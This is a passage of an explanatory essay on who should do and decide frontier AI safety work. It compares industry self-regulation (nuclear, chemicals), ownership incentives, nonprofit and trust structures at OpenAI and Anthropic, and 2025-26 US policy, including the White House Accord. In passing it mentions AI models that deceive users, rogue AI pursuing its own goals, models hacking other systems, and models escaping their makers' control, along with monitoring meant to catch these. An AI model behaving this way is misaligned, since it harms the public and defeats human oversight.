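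### What the companies have that outsiders lack

Apart from any incentive, companies have a practical advantage because they already have the models, computing power and staff. A researcher who wants to know why a model deceives people may need to examine its internal workings, retrain it in several ways and compare the results, which is impossible for someone who can only type questions into the finished product.

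AI companies have far more money to spend than the American government's AI institute. Anthropic has agreed to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That is at least $45 billion a year, more than 4,000 times the institute's entire budget. Hadfield and Freedman also point out that AI companies develop their systems in cycles of weeks and months, and regulators struggle to keep up.

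This is a strong reason for companies to do much of the research, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much is enough or whether a model is safe to release. A government could require them to give outsiders access, and could buy more computing power than it does now.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

Companies also have a reason to care about their rivals' safety. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's models weren't involved. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies disasters at the University of Bath, argues in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies are hostages of one another and should learn from an industry that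 was once in the same position.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a fairly minor cooling fault. Bhardwaj writes that public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. A panel set up by President Carter recommended a new industry body, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), and in December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

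INPO relied on peer inspection, sending teams of experienced operators from other plants to every nuclear plant in the country. The commentator Devanney, who has a low opinion of government inspectors, writes that these teams knew where the problems were and what to look for.

The plants also had a financial reason to cooperate. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, the operators of all American plants share the cost of a very large accident at any one of them. Devanney adds that INPO membership was voluntary in theory, but that a plant would have found it nearly impossible to get insurance without it.

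GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, makes clear that INPO had no legal authority over the utilities. That authority belonged to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licensed and inspected the plants and fined companies that broke its rules. King and Lenox note in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that INPO twice passed its assessment to the NRC, which carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

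In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees presents the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a surprising success for self-regulation. But he also calls the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" (quoted in King and Lenox). The NRC oversaw the same plants throughout, so we do not know how well INPO would have done without it. When a White House commission considered a similar body for the oil industry in 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, its co-chairman wanted the new body in addition to strong federal regulation.

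### The chemical industry's honour system

The chemical industry tried something similar without a regulator's backing. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Five years later, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group with about 180 members, created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

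Responsible Care included more than 100 management practices. One, for example, was to keep reducing waste, but each company decided by how much. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check their assessments. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so.

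King and Lenox tested whether it worked, using the emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported to the US government between 1987 and 1996. They gave more weight to more toxic chemicals. They predicted how much each plant would emit, given its size and line of business, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

The companies that joined were dirtier than similar companies that did not. King and Lenox suggest that poor performers had the most to gain from appearing responsible. They found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that members improved more slowly. The evidence of slower improvement is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in a stricter test that relied on companies joining or leaving the programme during those years.

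The study has other limits. Members may have reported their emissions more honestly, which would have made them look worse at the start. King and Lenox also measured routine pollution rather than accidents, which are the closer parallel to an AI disaster. The industry as a whole still cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributes this progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

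Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002 it had a new management system and a compulsory security programme that third parties verified. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that successful programmes discipline their members through pressure from outside organisations or the threat of government regulation, and often use third parties to check compliance.

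### Which precedent AI resembles

AI has something in common with both industries:

| | Nuclear power under INPO | Chemicals under early Responsible Care | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies involved | Fewer than in chemicals | About 180 | A handful |
| One company's accident hurts the others | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Competition between them | Limited by regulation | Ordinary | Intense |
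| Who checks their safety | Operators from the industry, and the NRC | Each company itself | The companies, with some outside evaluators |
| Penalty for ignoring the industry's rules | Loss of insurance, possible shutdown | Expulsion, never used | None in law |

The small number of companies is an advantage because five companies can watch one another much more easily than 180 can, and none of them can expect to go unnoticed.

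Competition makes peer inspection harder. A nuclear plant had little to lose by letting another utility's engineers look around, but an OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would see valuable secrets. Thezvi writes that companies have not given even independent evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Antitrust law is another obstacle, since it often limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another for breaking a shared agreement.

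AI inspectors would also have less experience and data to draw on. INPO's teams could recognise a badly run plant because they had worked in well-run ones, whereas nobody has yet safely run an AI system far more capable than people. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies only because the government made the companies publish their emissions, and no comparable public record exists for AI companies.

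The biggest difference from nuclear power is the lack of a penalty. The White House accord will give each company an external auditor, as Responsible Care eventually did for security, but no American regulator can shut down a frontier model the way the NRC could shut down a reactor. David Sacks has suggested that insurers could provide the penalty. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the accord, he said, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors and officers, leaving them personally exposed. This would work a little like INPO's hold over uninsured plants. But Infosecurity Magazine reports that major insurers are seeking permission to exclude AI claims from directors' policies. If they do, executives will have no cover for AI claims to lose, so the threat of denying it won't work.

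## What removing the profit motive changes, and who besides government lacks it

If customers, courts and other companies don't push a frontier company to take enough care, another remedy is to give some of the work to people who cannot profit from it. Profit gives an owner a reason to cut corners, but also a reason to come up with good ideas. Removing the profit motive takes away both reasons, so the effect on safety depends on which matters more.

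### Cuts and improvements

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) works through this trade-off by asking when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a company. Its main example is prisons. A government can specify in a contract how many meals a prisoner gets, but it cannot describe in advance every situation in which a guard should refrain from using force. Economists call this kind of quality non-contractible, because no court could tell whether the contractor had delivered it.

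In the model, whoever runs the prison can look for ways to save money and ways to improve it. Saving money tends to damage the aspects of quality that the contract doesn't specify.

A private owner controls the building and the staff, so the owner can cut costs without asking anyone, and keeps the savings because the contract fixes the price. To earn anything from an improvement, the owner has to renegotiate with the government, and the two sides split the gain. A public manager needs the government's permission both to cut costs and to make improvements. The government will refuse a cut that does more harm than good. But it can have someone else carry out a manager's good idea, so the manager expects only a small reward.

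Suppose a cost cut would save 10 but reduce the value of quality by 15, while an improvement worth 20 would take its developer 8 worth of effort. The private owner keeps half the value of an improvement and the public manager keeps a quarter.

The owner makes the cut, gaining 10 while other people lose 15. The owner also makes the improvement, because half of the 20 it produces is more than the 8 of effort it takes. Society loses 5 on the cut and gains 12 on the improvement, a net gain of 7. The public manager does neither, because the government blocks the cut and a quarter of the 20 is only 5, less than the 8 of effort.

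Changing one number at a time can reverse the result:

| Case | Society's gain under the private owner | Society's gain under the public manager |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 7 | 0 |
| The cut destroys 30 instead of 15 | −8 | 0 |
| The improvement takes 4 of effort instead of 8 | 11 | 16 |
| The improvement takes 12 of effort instead of 8 | −5 | 0 |

The private owner does better only when the improvement takes between 5 and 10 units of effort, so that the owner makes it and the manager doesn't, and when society gains more from it than it loses from the cut. Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should run a service themselves when cuts can do great damage and improvements matter little. They think this describes police forces and armies very well, and prisons fairly well. They favour private companies for rubbish collection and weapons production.

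In the model, the public manager leaves quality alone because someone else has to approve any cut and the manager doesn't get the savings, not because the manager is a better person than the private owner.

Two features of safety work at a frontier company favour the public manager: it is hard to put in a contract, and cutting it could do enormous damage. A law can require a company to run a particular test, but it can't easily require the company to look hard for a danger nobody has thought of. A company can also shorten the testing before a release, or move computing power from safety researchers to a product team, and outsiders might not find out until something goes wrong.

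But research consists mostly of improvements. For example, someone has to invent a way to tell whether a model is deceiving its users, and an institution that gives its staff little reason to invent things would be bad at such work.

The private owner's advantage at inventing depends on a customer who will pay. The prison owner gets half the value of an improvement because the government wants to buy it. A frontier company's customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but not much for the protection of strangers. Suppose the company kept only 5% of an improvement's value, the same share it bore of the harm in the earlier example. It would receive 1 for 8 of effort, so it would not make the improvement, but it would still make the cut. Private ownership would then leave society 5 worse off, compared with 0 under the public manager.

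So the model gives a good reason to keep profit away from decisions about how long to test an AI system and whether to release it. It gives a weaker reason to take research out of companies when their customers value the results. For research that customers don't value, a government could restore the incentive by paying for useful findings, whoever makes them. All of this assumes that the government can recognise quality and cares about it. If officials approved every cut that saved money, society would lose the same 5 as it does under the private owner.

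### Evidence from nursing homes

Nursing homes are a good place to test the model, because residents are often too ill to judge their care or move elsewhere. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) studies American nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which often borrow to buy companies and usually aim to sell them at a profit within a few years.

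Comparing death rates directly would be misleading, because the funds' homes took in healthier patients. Patients tend to choose a home near where they live, so Gupta and colleagues used distance to separate the effect of ownership from differences in patients' health. If similar patients end up in different homes mainly because of where they live, a difference in death rates probably comes from the homes.

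"Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare: Private Equity Investment in Nursing Homes" found that private equity ownership raised the death rate among short-stay patients by 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. A 2021 version of the paper put the increase in the death rate at 10%, or about 20,000 additional deaths over twelve years.

This is strong evidence that owners' incentives can cause deaths. But most American nursing homes already belonged to for-profit companies, so the study mainly compares owners under strong pressure to raise profits quickly with owners under less pressure, rather than for-profit owners with nonprofit ones.

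*Quality of Care in For-Profit and Not-for-Profit Nursing Homes* (Comondore et al., 2009) reviewed 82 studies. Every statistically significant difference favoured the nonprofit homes in 40 of them and the for-profit homes in three, while the rest had less consistent results. Nonprofits seem to give better care on average, though many of the studies could not rule out that the nonprofit homes had different patients or more money.

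We should be careful about applying either result to AI. Good care in a nursing home depends mostly on having enough nurses and much less on inventing new methods. Hart and colleagues' model predicts that profit will do worst in such cases.

### What a nonprofit can and cannot promise

A nonprofit can earn a surplus, but the law forbids it from distributing that surplus to the people who control it. Henry Hansmann calls this the nondistribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). The earlier definition of an actor without a profit motive applies the same rule to governments and public universities.

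Hansmann explains that such a rule helps protect people who can't easily check what they are paying for. Someone who gives money for famine relief is buying food for strangers in another country, and can't easily check that it arrived. A for-profit relief company could deliver less food and keep the difference. A nonprofit's directors have less reason to do this because they can't pocket what they save. Hansmann calls this problem "contract failure", and it applies to AI safety too, since the public can't inspect most of the protection it would be paying for.

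The constraint doesn't stop a nonprofit from paying good salaries, expanding for its own sake, or pursuing prestige. A nonprofit also can't sell shares, which is a serious handicap in frontier AI because the industry needs so much capital.

In the worked example, a nonprofit director has little reason to make the harmful cut but also cannot keep half the value of the improvement. If the director cares only about a salary, the nonprofit does no better than the public manager. But if the director believes in the work enough to value the improvement at 10, the director makes the improvement without the harmful cut, and society gains 12, more than under either alternative. A nonprofit's performance therefore depends heavily on the people it attracts.

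Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues for a network of independent nonprofit laboratories in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Journal of Democracy, 2023). The laboratories would study how to defend people against rogue AI, meaning AI that pursues dangerous goals of its own. He thinks they should be nonprofits because commercial aims could conflict with safety. He also warns that government money can come with conditions, so he does not treat government as the obvious alternative to companies.

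Bengio started a nonprofit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It is trying to build what he calls Scientist AI, a system without goals of its own that estimates how likely a statement is to be true. One use would be to check an AI agent's actions before it takes them. Scientist AI would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm and block the action if the chance was too high.

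In January 2026, LawZero announced a board that included the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio told Fortune that month that he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. LawZero has not yet shown that its approach works at the scale of frontier models, but it does show that an actor outside government without a profit motive can choose research that companies have less reason to pursue, since companies earn much of their money from AI agents.

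### Nonprofits and governments compared

Nonprofits are sometimes at least as well funded as government bodies doing similar work. LawZero's first $30 million would have paid for the American government's AI institute for three years, or for its British counterpart for about four and a half months. But a government can multiply its spending by passing a budget, while a nonprofit has to persuade donors. Those donors can have interests of their own, particularly if they made their money from AI.

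By default, nonprofits and governments have similar access to AI models. Both can download and freely experiment on an open-weight model, one whose maker publishes its trained parameters. Both need a company's permission to examine its most capable private model, unless the law gives a state AI institute a right of access. Governments also have classified knowledge about weapons, which helps them judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen or a warhead is dangerous.

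Public universities can study topics that nobody will pay for, but few can afford the computing power to train anything close to a frontier model.

The largest difference between government and other actors without a profit motive is still the power to compel. A nonprofit that finds a dangerous flaw can tell the company or publish the finding, but only a government can force the company to act. Other actors without a profit motive can therefore do much of the research, but only government can make binding rules. If companies could remove profit from their decisions about releasing models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to do, they could also make those decisions without a profit motive.

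### OpenAI's changing structure

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015 and hoped to raise $1 billion in donations, but it received about $130 million. When it created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, it capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

A cap that high discourages gambles on enormous returns but not everyday corner-cutting. Suppose investors can choose between a careful plan that returns 90 times their money for certain and a reckless plan with a one in ten chance of returning 1,000 times. Without a cap, the reckless plan looks better because it returns 100 times their money on average. With the cap, it returns only 10 times on average, far less than the careful plan. But if a careful plan returns 20 times their money and a careless one returns 30, the cap makes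 no difference, and investors still make more from the careless plan.

The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They used that freedom in November 2023, when they fired Altman. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. TIME adds that employees held valuable shares and that Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return. Altman returned within five days.

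Toner and McCauley concluded from this that self-governance cannot withstand profit incentives. But the directors had no shares to protect, and they acted against the investors' wishes. They failed because the company could not run without its staff and its investors' money, and it could lose both.

In October 2025, OpenAI completed another restructuring, which turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the caps on investors' returns. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint every director of the corporation, and its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions.

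OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that its directors must consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. If followed, this rule removes the profit motive from the decisions where Hart and colleagues' model gives the best reason to remove it, and leaves it in place for all others.

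Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who studies these structures, doubts that it settles much. He told Gioino that Altman selected the current board, and nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board. Those directors must set aside the company's revenue when they act for the Foundation. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public, Fried would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to change the agreement.

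The Foundation also has a financial interest. It received about 26% of OpenAI in the restructuring, a stake worth roughly $130 billion at the time. Its directors can't keep that money for themselves, so the Foundation meets Hansmann's test. But it could give away far more if OpenAI's shares rise, and a director who wants to cure diseases could see that as a strong reason to release the next model on time.

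### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic was founded as a public benefit corporation, so its directors have always had to weigh a public purpose against profit. In Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the company says it balances its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated public benefit of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

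The duty to balance is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue over it, so a member of the public harmed by a model would need a different claim. Courts also give directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance.

Anthropic therefore added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has places for five trustees and can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the arrangements insulate the trustees from any financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock, Class T, which carries the right to elect directors but no meaningful claim on profits. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority of the board.

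An important limit on the trust's powers was that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The trust's legal designers call this a "failsafe" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), and they made the required supermajority grow over time as the technology became more powerful. The site ailabwatch points out in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that much of the stockholders' power over the trust came from a separate agreement that outsiders could not read.

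Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter think the failsafe, which critics feared could leave the trust powerless, is the best part of the design. Their paper *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, which Gioino describes, considers the only three companies they know of that have given guardians of a mission the power to overrule investors. The other two are OpenAI and the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

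When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 that board decided to stop selling ice cream through the company's Israeli licensee. Unilever then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and state pension funds sold its shares. The next year Unilever overrode the board and gave the licensee permanent rights, and it later spun off its ice cream business. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI's directors had a similar experience in 2023, since Altman stayed and the directors most concerned about safety left.

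They argue that guardians whom investors can remove will avoid provoking them, and so will last longer and achieve more. Three companies are a small sample, but the reasoning is plausible. It is also discouraging for anyone who hoped a trust would make government unnecessary. A guardian who backs off whenever investors object strongly can win small concessions on safety, but will probably lose on the decisions that matter most, which are those that would cost investors a great deal, such as holding back a model for a year.

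Being independent of profit also doesn't give trustees knowledge of AI. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted in 2026 that the trust was down to three members: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works on global health; Richard Fontaine, a national security expert; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. He thought they could represent concerns about foreign policy and economic disruption better than concerns about losing control of AI. After reading Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing, thezvi concluded that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

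### What the stock-market listing changed

Investors bought 1.127 billion Anthropic shares at $83 each in an offering that closed on 20 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company also sold $26 billion of stock privately. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to list its shares, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion.

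Ordinarily, a listing exposes managers to more pressure for profit, because shareholders can vote out directors who disappoint them. Anthropic's new shareholders can't do this. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, uses the final prospectus to explain who holds the votes:

| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election of four of the seven directors, one of them subject to an additional approval |
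| The seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other three directors |
| Holders of ordinary Class A shares, including the public | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote |
| Amazon, Google and other partners holding Class N shares | No general vote |

The founders hold their 50.1% through a single Class F share, which gives them no claim on profits. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026) compares seven drafts of Anthropic's filing and finds no founder share in the first. A later draft added it, with no expiry date. If the founders cannot agree on a vote, its votes are cast in the same proportions as everyone else's.

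So the listing moved power from outside investors to the founders. By thezvi's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust together with the employees. Employees receive a special class of shares for certain votes, almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. If he is right, the power to overrule the trust, which Fried admired as a failsafe, has largely passed from investors to insiders.

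Whether that is good for safety depends on the insiders. The founders left OpenAI partly over how to develop AI, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* quotes Anthropic calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They also have a lot of money at stake. Financial Express lists 241 million to 245 million ordinary shares for each founder, including some stock options, which would be worth about $20 billion at the offering price. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That would leave each of them about $4 billion, and they may also care how much their charities receive.

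By Hansmann's test, Anthropic has a profit motive, but the trustees who elect most of its board do not. Their power to elect that majority will matter most if they disagree with the founders, and there is no public record of a serious disagreement between them.

The listing made the public benefit duty easier to enforce. In a private company, shareholders need at least 2% of the shares to sue over it, a stake worth more than $19 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation. In a listed company, Delaware law requires only $2 million worth of shares, or about 24,000 shares at the offering price. A wealthy critic of Anthropic could now buy enough shares to sue, but would still have to persuade a court that directors had exceeded their wide discretion.

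Anthropic also warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests". Demand was still nearly seven times the number of shares available, according to Mascarenhas and Lipschultz. The buyers may have been willing to pay for safety, or they may have expected it to cost them very little.

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Less than two weeks later, he said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. The National reports that the shares were up more than 8% that day. Investors evidently did not panic, but six weeks is short, and AI shares were moving a lot for other reasons.

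A longer delay would make it harder for Anthropic to pay its bills. Zinner puts its contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company kept about $117 billion from the share sales and had about $132 billion in June. Even if it had spent none of that money, some $650 billion would have to come from future revenue or new investors. Thezvi quotes a report that Anthropic must pay for much of its cloud computing "regardless of actual usage", so it would still owe those payments if it stopped work.

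Several of the suppliers are now shareholders too. Their new shares carry no general vote, but their contracts give them other rights, such as conditions on when Anthropic can draw financing and remedies for unpaid rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't mean a supplier has used them to pressure the company.

A nonprofit that had signed the same contracts would owe the same money and would need to sell capable models to pay its suppliers, even if nobody could take its surplus as profit. Removing the profit motive from the people in charge therefore leaves much of the commercial pressure in place, unless someone also pays for the computing power. Few donors could do that, and a government that did would have to decide how much it wanted the models for its own use.

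## The motives governments have instead of profit

A government that paid for frontier models would have its own reasons for wanting them. The third premise is only that government lacks the profit motive, but people who use the argument usually also make the doubtful assumption that government would put the public's safety first.

### Votes, budgets and national power

Public choice theory, a branch of economics, assumes that people in politics pursue their own interests much as people in markets do. A politician wants to win the next election, the head of an agency wants a larger budget, and a president wants the country to be stronger than its rivals. They may also care about preventing a disaster, but voters rarely reward anyone for preventing one.

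The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that regulation often protects the market share of dominant firms, so those firms may welcome it. Suppose a rule costs each of 340 million Americans $1 a year and passes the money to five companies. Each company gains $68 million a year, which pays for a lot of lobbying, while nobody else loses enough to make writing to Congress worthwhile. Economists call lobbying for such a rule rent-seeking, which means gaining income through political favours instead of by producing something people want.

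Some opponents of AI regulation build on these ideas. They expect governments to be short-sighted, compete militarily and favour well-organised groups, and they think this would make AI more dangerous.

The earlier example of a company choosing its safety spending can show how much short-sightedness matters. The company left a 0.2% chance of disaster, while the best choice for society would have left 0.01%. Suppose a government sets the amount instead and counts only the harm within its borders, a quarter of the total. It would require $322 million, leaving a 0.04% chance. If its officials also ignore everything after the next election, and half of the expected harm would come later, they would require $253 million, leaving a 0.08% chance. That is less risk than the company accepted, but eight times as much as is best for society.

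Military competition is a more serious problem because it gives a government a reason to want the technology sooner. Governments regulated civilian nuclear power strictly while they raced one another to build thousands of nuclear weapons. They could do the same with AI, restricting what companies sell to the public while pushing ahead with autonomous weapons and surveillance.

Opponents of regulation also warn that politicians use safety campaigns for other purposes. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted Altman's warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Opponents cite the National Environmental Policy Act as an example of what can happen later. The law came out of the environmental movement around 1970 and makes federal agencies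 study the effects of projects they approve. Critics say it now holds up solar and wind farms, while some oil and gas projects have exemptions.

These arguments show that a government could do harm, but not that it always will. In 2024 the Biden administration appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on keeping AI under human control, to a senior post at the US AI Safety Institute. That appointment is hard to explain as a bid for votes. A government could also restrict companies while still building military AI, but armed forces rely on companies' commercial research, so rules that slowed the companies would probably slow military AI as well.

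### What keeps officials in check

People who want government involved can accept that officials are self-interested but point to the checks on them. Voters can remove a government, whereas Anthropic's public shareholders cannot outvote its founders. Courts can overturn an agency's decision. Open-records laws can require an agency to release documents that a company could keep private.

Two imperfect motives may also offset each other. A company earns more if it releases a model early. An official who approves a model gets the blame if it causes a disaster, but little credit if a useful product arrives six months sooner. The company will tend to be too hasty and the official too cautious, so requiring both to agree could work better than letting either decide alone.

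Government approval only helps if officials' motives oppose the company's. If officials are as eager for speed as the company is, their approval adds very little.

The checks can also fail, because voters cannot judge a policy they are not allowed to read. In August 2026 the White House reviewed its framework for evaluating AI models with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but would not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

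### How governments behave under their own rules

Environmental law offers an unusual chance to compare public and private organisations, because the same rules cover both. In *When Governments Regulate Governments*, Konisky and Teodoro (2016) tested whether public bodies obey those rules more often than companies that do the same work.

There is reason to expect public bodies to comply with environmental rules less well than companies do. A company that needs new pollution controls can usually raise its prices to pay for them, while a public manager has to win political support for the money. Public bodies also have less to fear from punishment. A fine on a city's water utility falls on the same people the regulator is trying to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the US Navy.

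Konisky and Teodoro examined 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned about 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities. They adjusted their comparison for differences in size, past violations, location, and the surrounding county's income and unemployment rate.

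| What they measured | Public facilities compared with private ones |
|---|---|
| Breaking any Clean Air Act rule | 9% more likely |
| High-priority Clean Air Act violations | 20% more likely |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more |
| Failures to test or report on drinking water | 29% more |
| Receiving a fine after violating the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely |
| Facing formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely |

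The air-pollution differences are small in absolute terms, about one percentage point each. The evidence on punishment is weaker than the evidence on violations, since only the difference in fines was statistically significant. When Konisky and Teodoro widened the air-pollution sample to include many other kinds of facility, public ones still had more violations, but the difference could have been due to chance.

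Some public facilities may have harder jobs. In *How Does the Deterrence Effect of Regulatory Enforcement Differ*, Earnhart and Jacobson found signs that forces outside managers' control affect violations at publicly owned treatment works. They also think motives other than money may lead public managers to respond more strongly when a regulator intervenes.

Still, removing the profit motive did not make these organisations more careful, although it seems to have done so in nursing homes. The difference may be that a power plant's pollution harms people outside the plant, and a public manager with a tight budget has much the same reason to neglect them as a private manager does.

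This study is better evidence against a public AI laboratory than against public regulation of AI, because the regulators in it were at least as tough on private companies as on public bodies. In 1977 the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal suggested that people who want more regulation may have to leave day-to-day management in private hands. Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015) mentions stronger incentives and more help for public agencies as remedies besides privatisation.

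### American policy in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI set a goal of "global AI dominance". That June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The House Science Committee (2026) lists the center's new tasks, the first of which was to serve as the industry's main government contact for testing and research.

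By the spring of 2026 some officials wanted tighter controls. The Next Web reports that a draft executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing before a model's release. The White House scrapped that version in May, and the order Trump eventually signed asks companies to submit models voluntarily 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised it, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled in its first year".

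The government could be much more forceful when it wanted to be. In June the Commerce Department used export controls (legal limits on sending technology abroad) to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations. The paper cites two legal scholars who consider this kind of "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than a law.

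This episode suggests that the desire for national power can sometimes improve safety. A government that fears its rivals has a strong reason to stop them from stealing or misusing a model. It has less reason to slow development over the risk that a model might escape its makers' control, because a rival could then catch up.

The pursuit of national power can also work against safety. The administration fell out with Anthropic over the limits the company wanted to keep on military use of its models. Anthropic, a company with investors, wanted more restraint than the government, which was its customer.

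In September, after a run of security incidents at AI companies, Sacks said in an interview that developers were responsible for keeping AI safe and that alarm about it was "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). Trump promised not to "stifle" the technology (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). American policy has therefore mostly matched the companies' commercial interests, and the government's motives and the companies' profit motive have done little to offset each other.

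### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of its text. Each company agreed to four things:

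1. Monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they don't hack other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and to see that problems are fixed.
3. Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
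4. Appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all of this.

An auditor can find that a company's controls work "as intended" even if the company designed them to catch too little. The parts of the accord that The Western Journal reproduces set no limit on acceptable risk, and they leave the companies to develop the standards themselves.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology develops. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

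At the follow-up meeting on 3 December, the companies said they wanted the board committees to meet by 31 January 2027. The Czech report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026) adds that these committees will judge whether the accord has been followed. Some of a company's own directors will therefore decide whether it has kept its promises.

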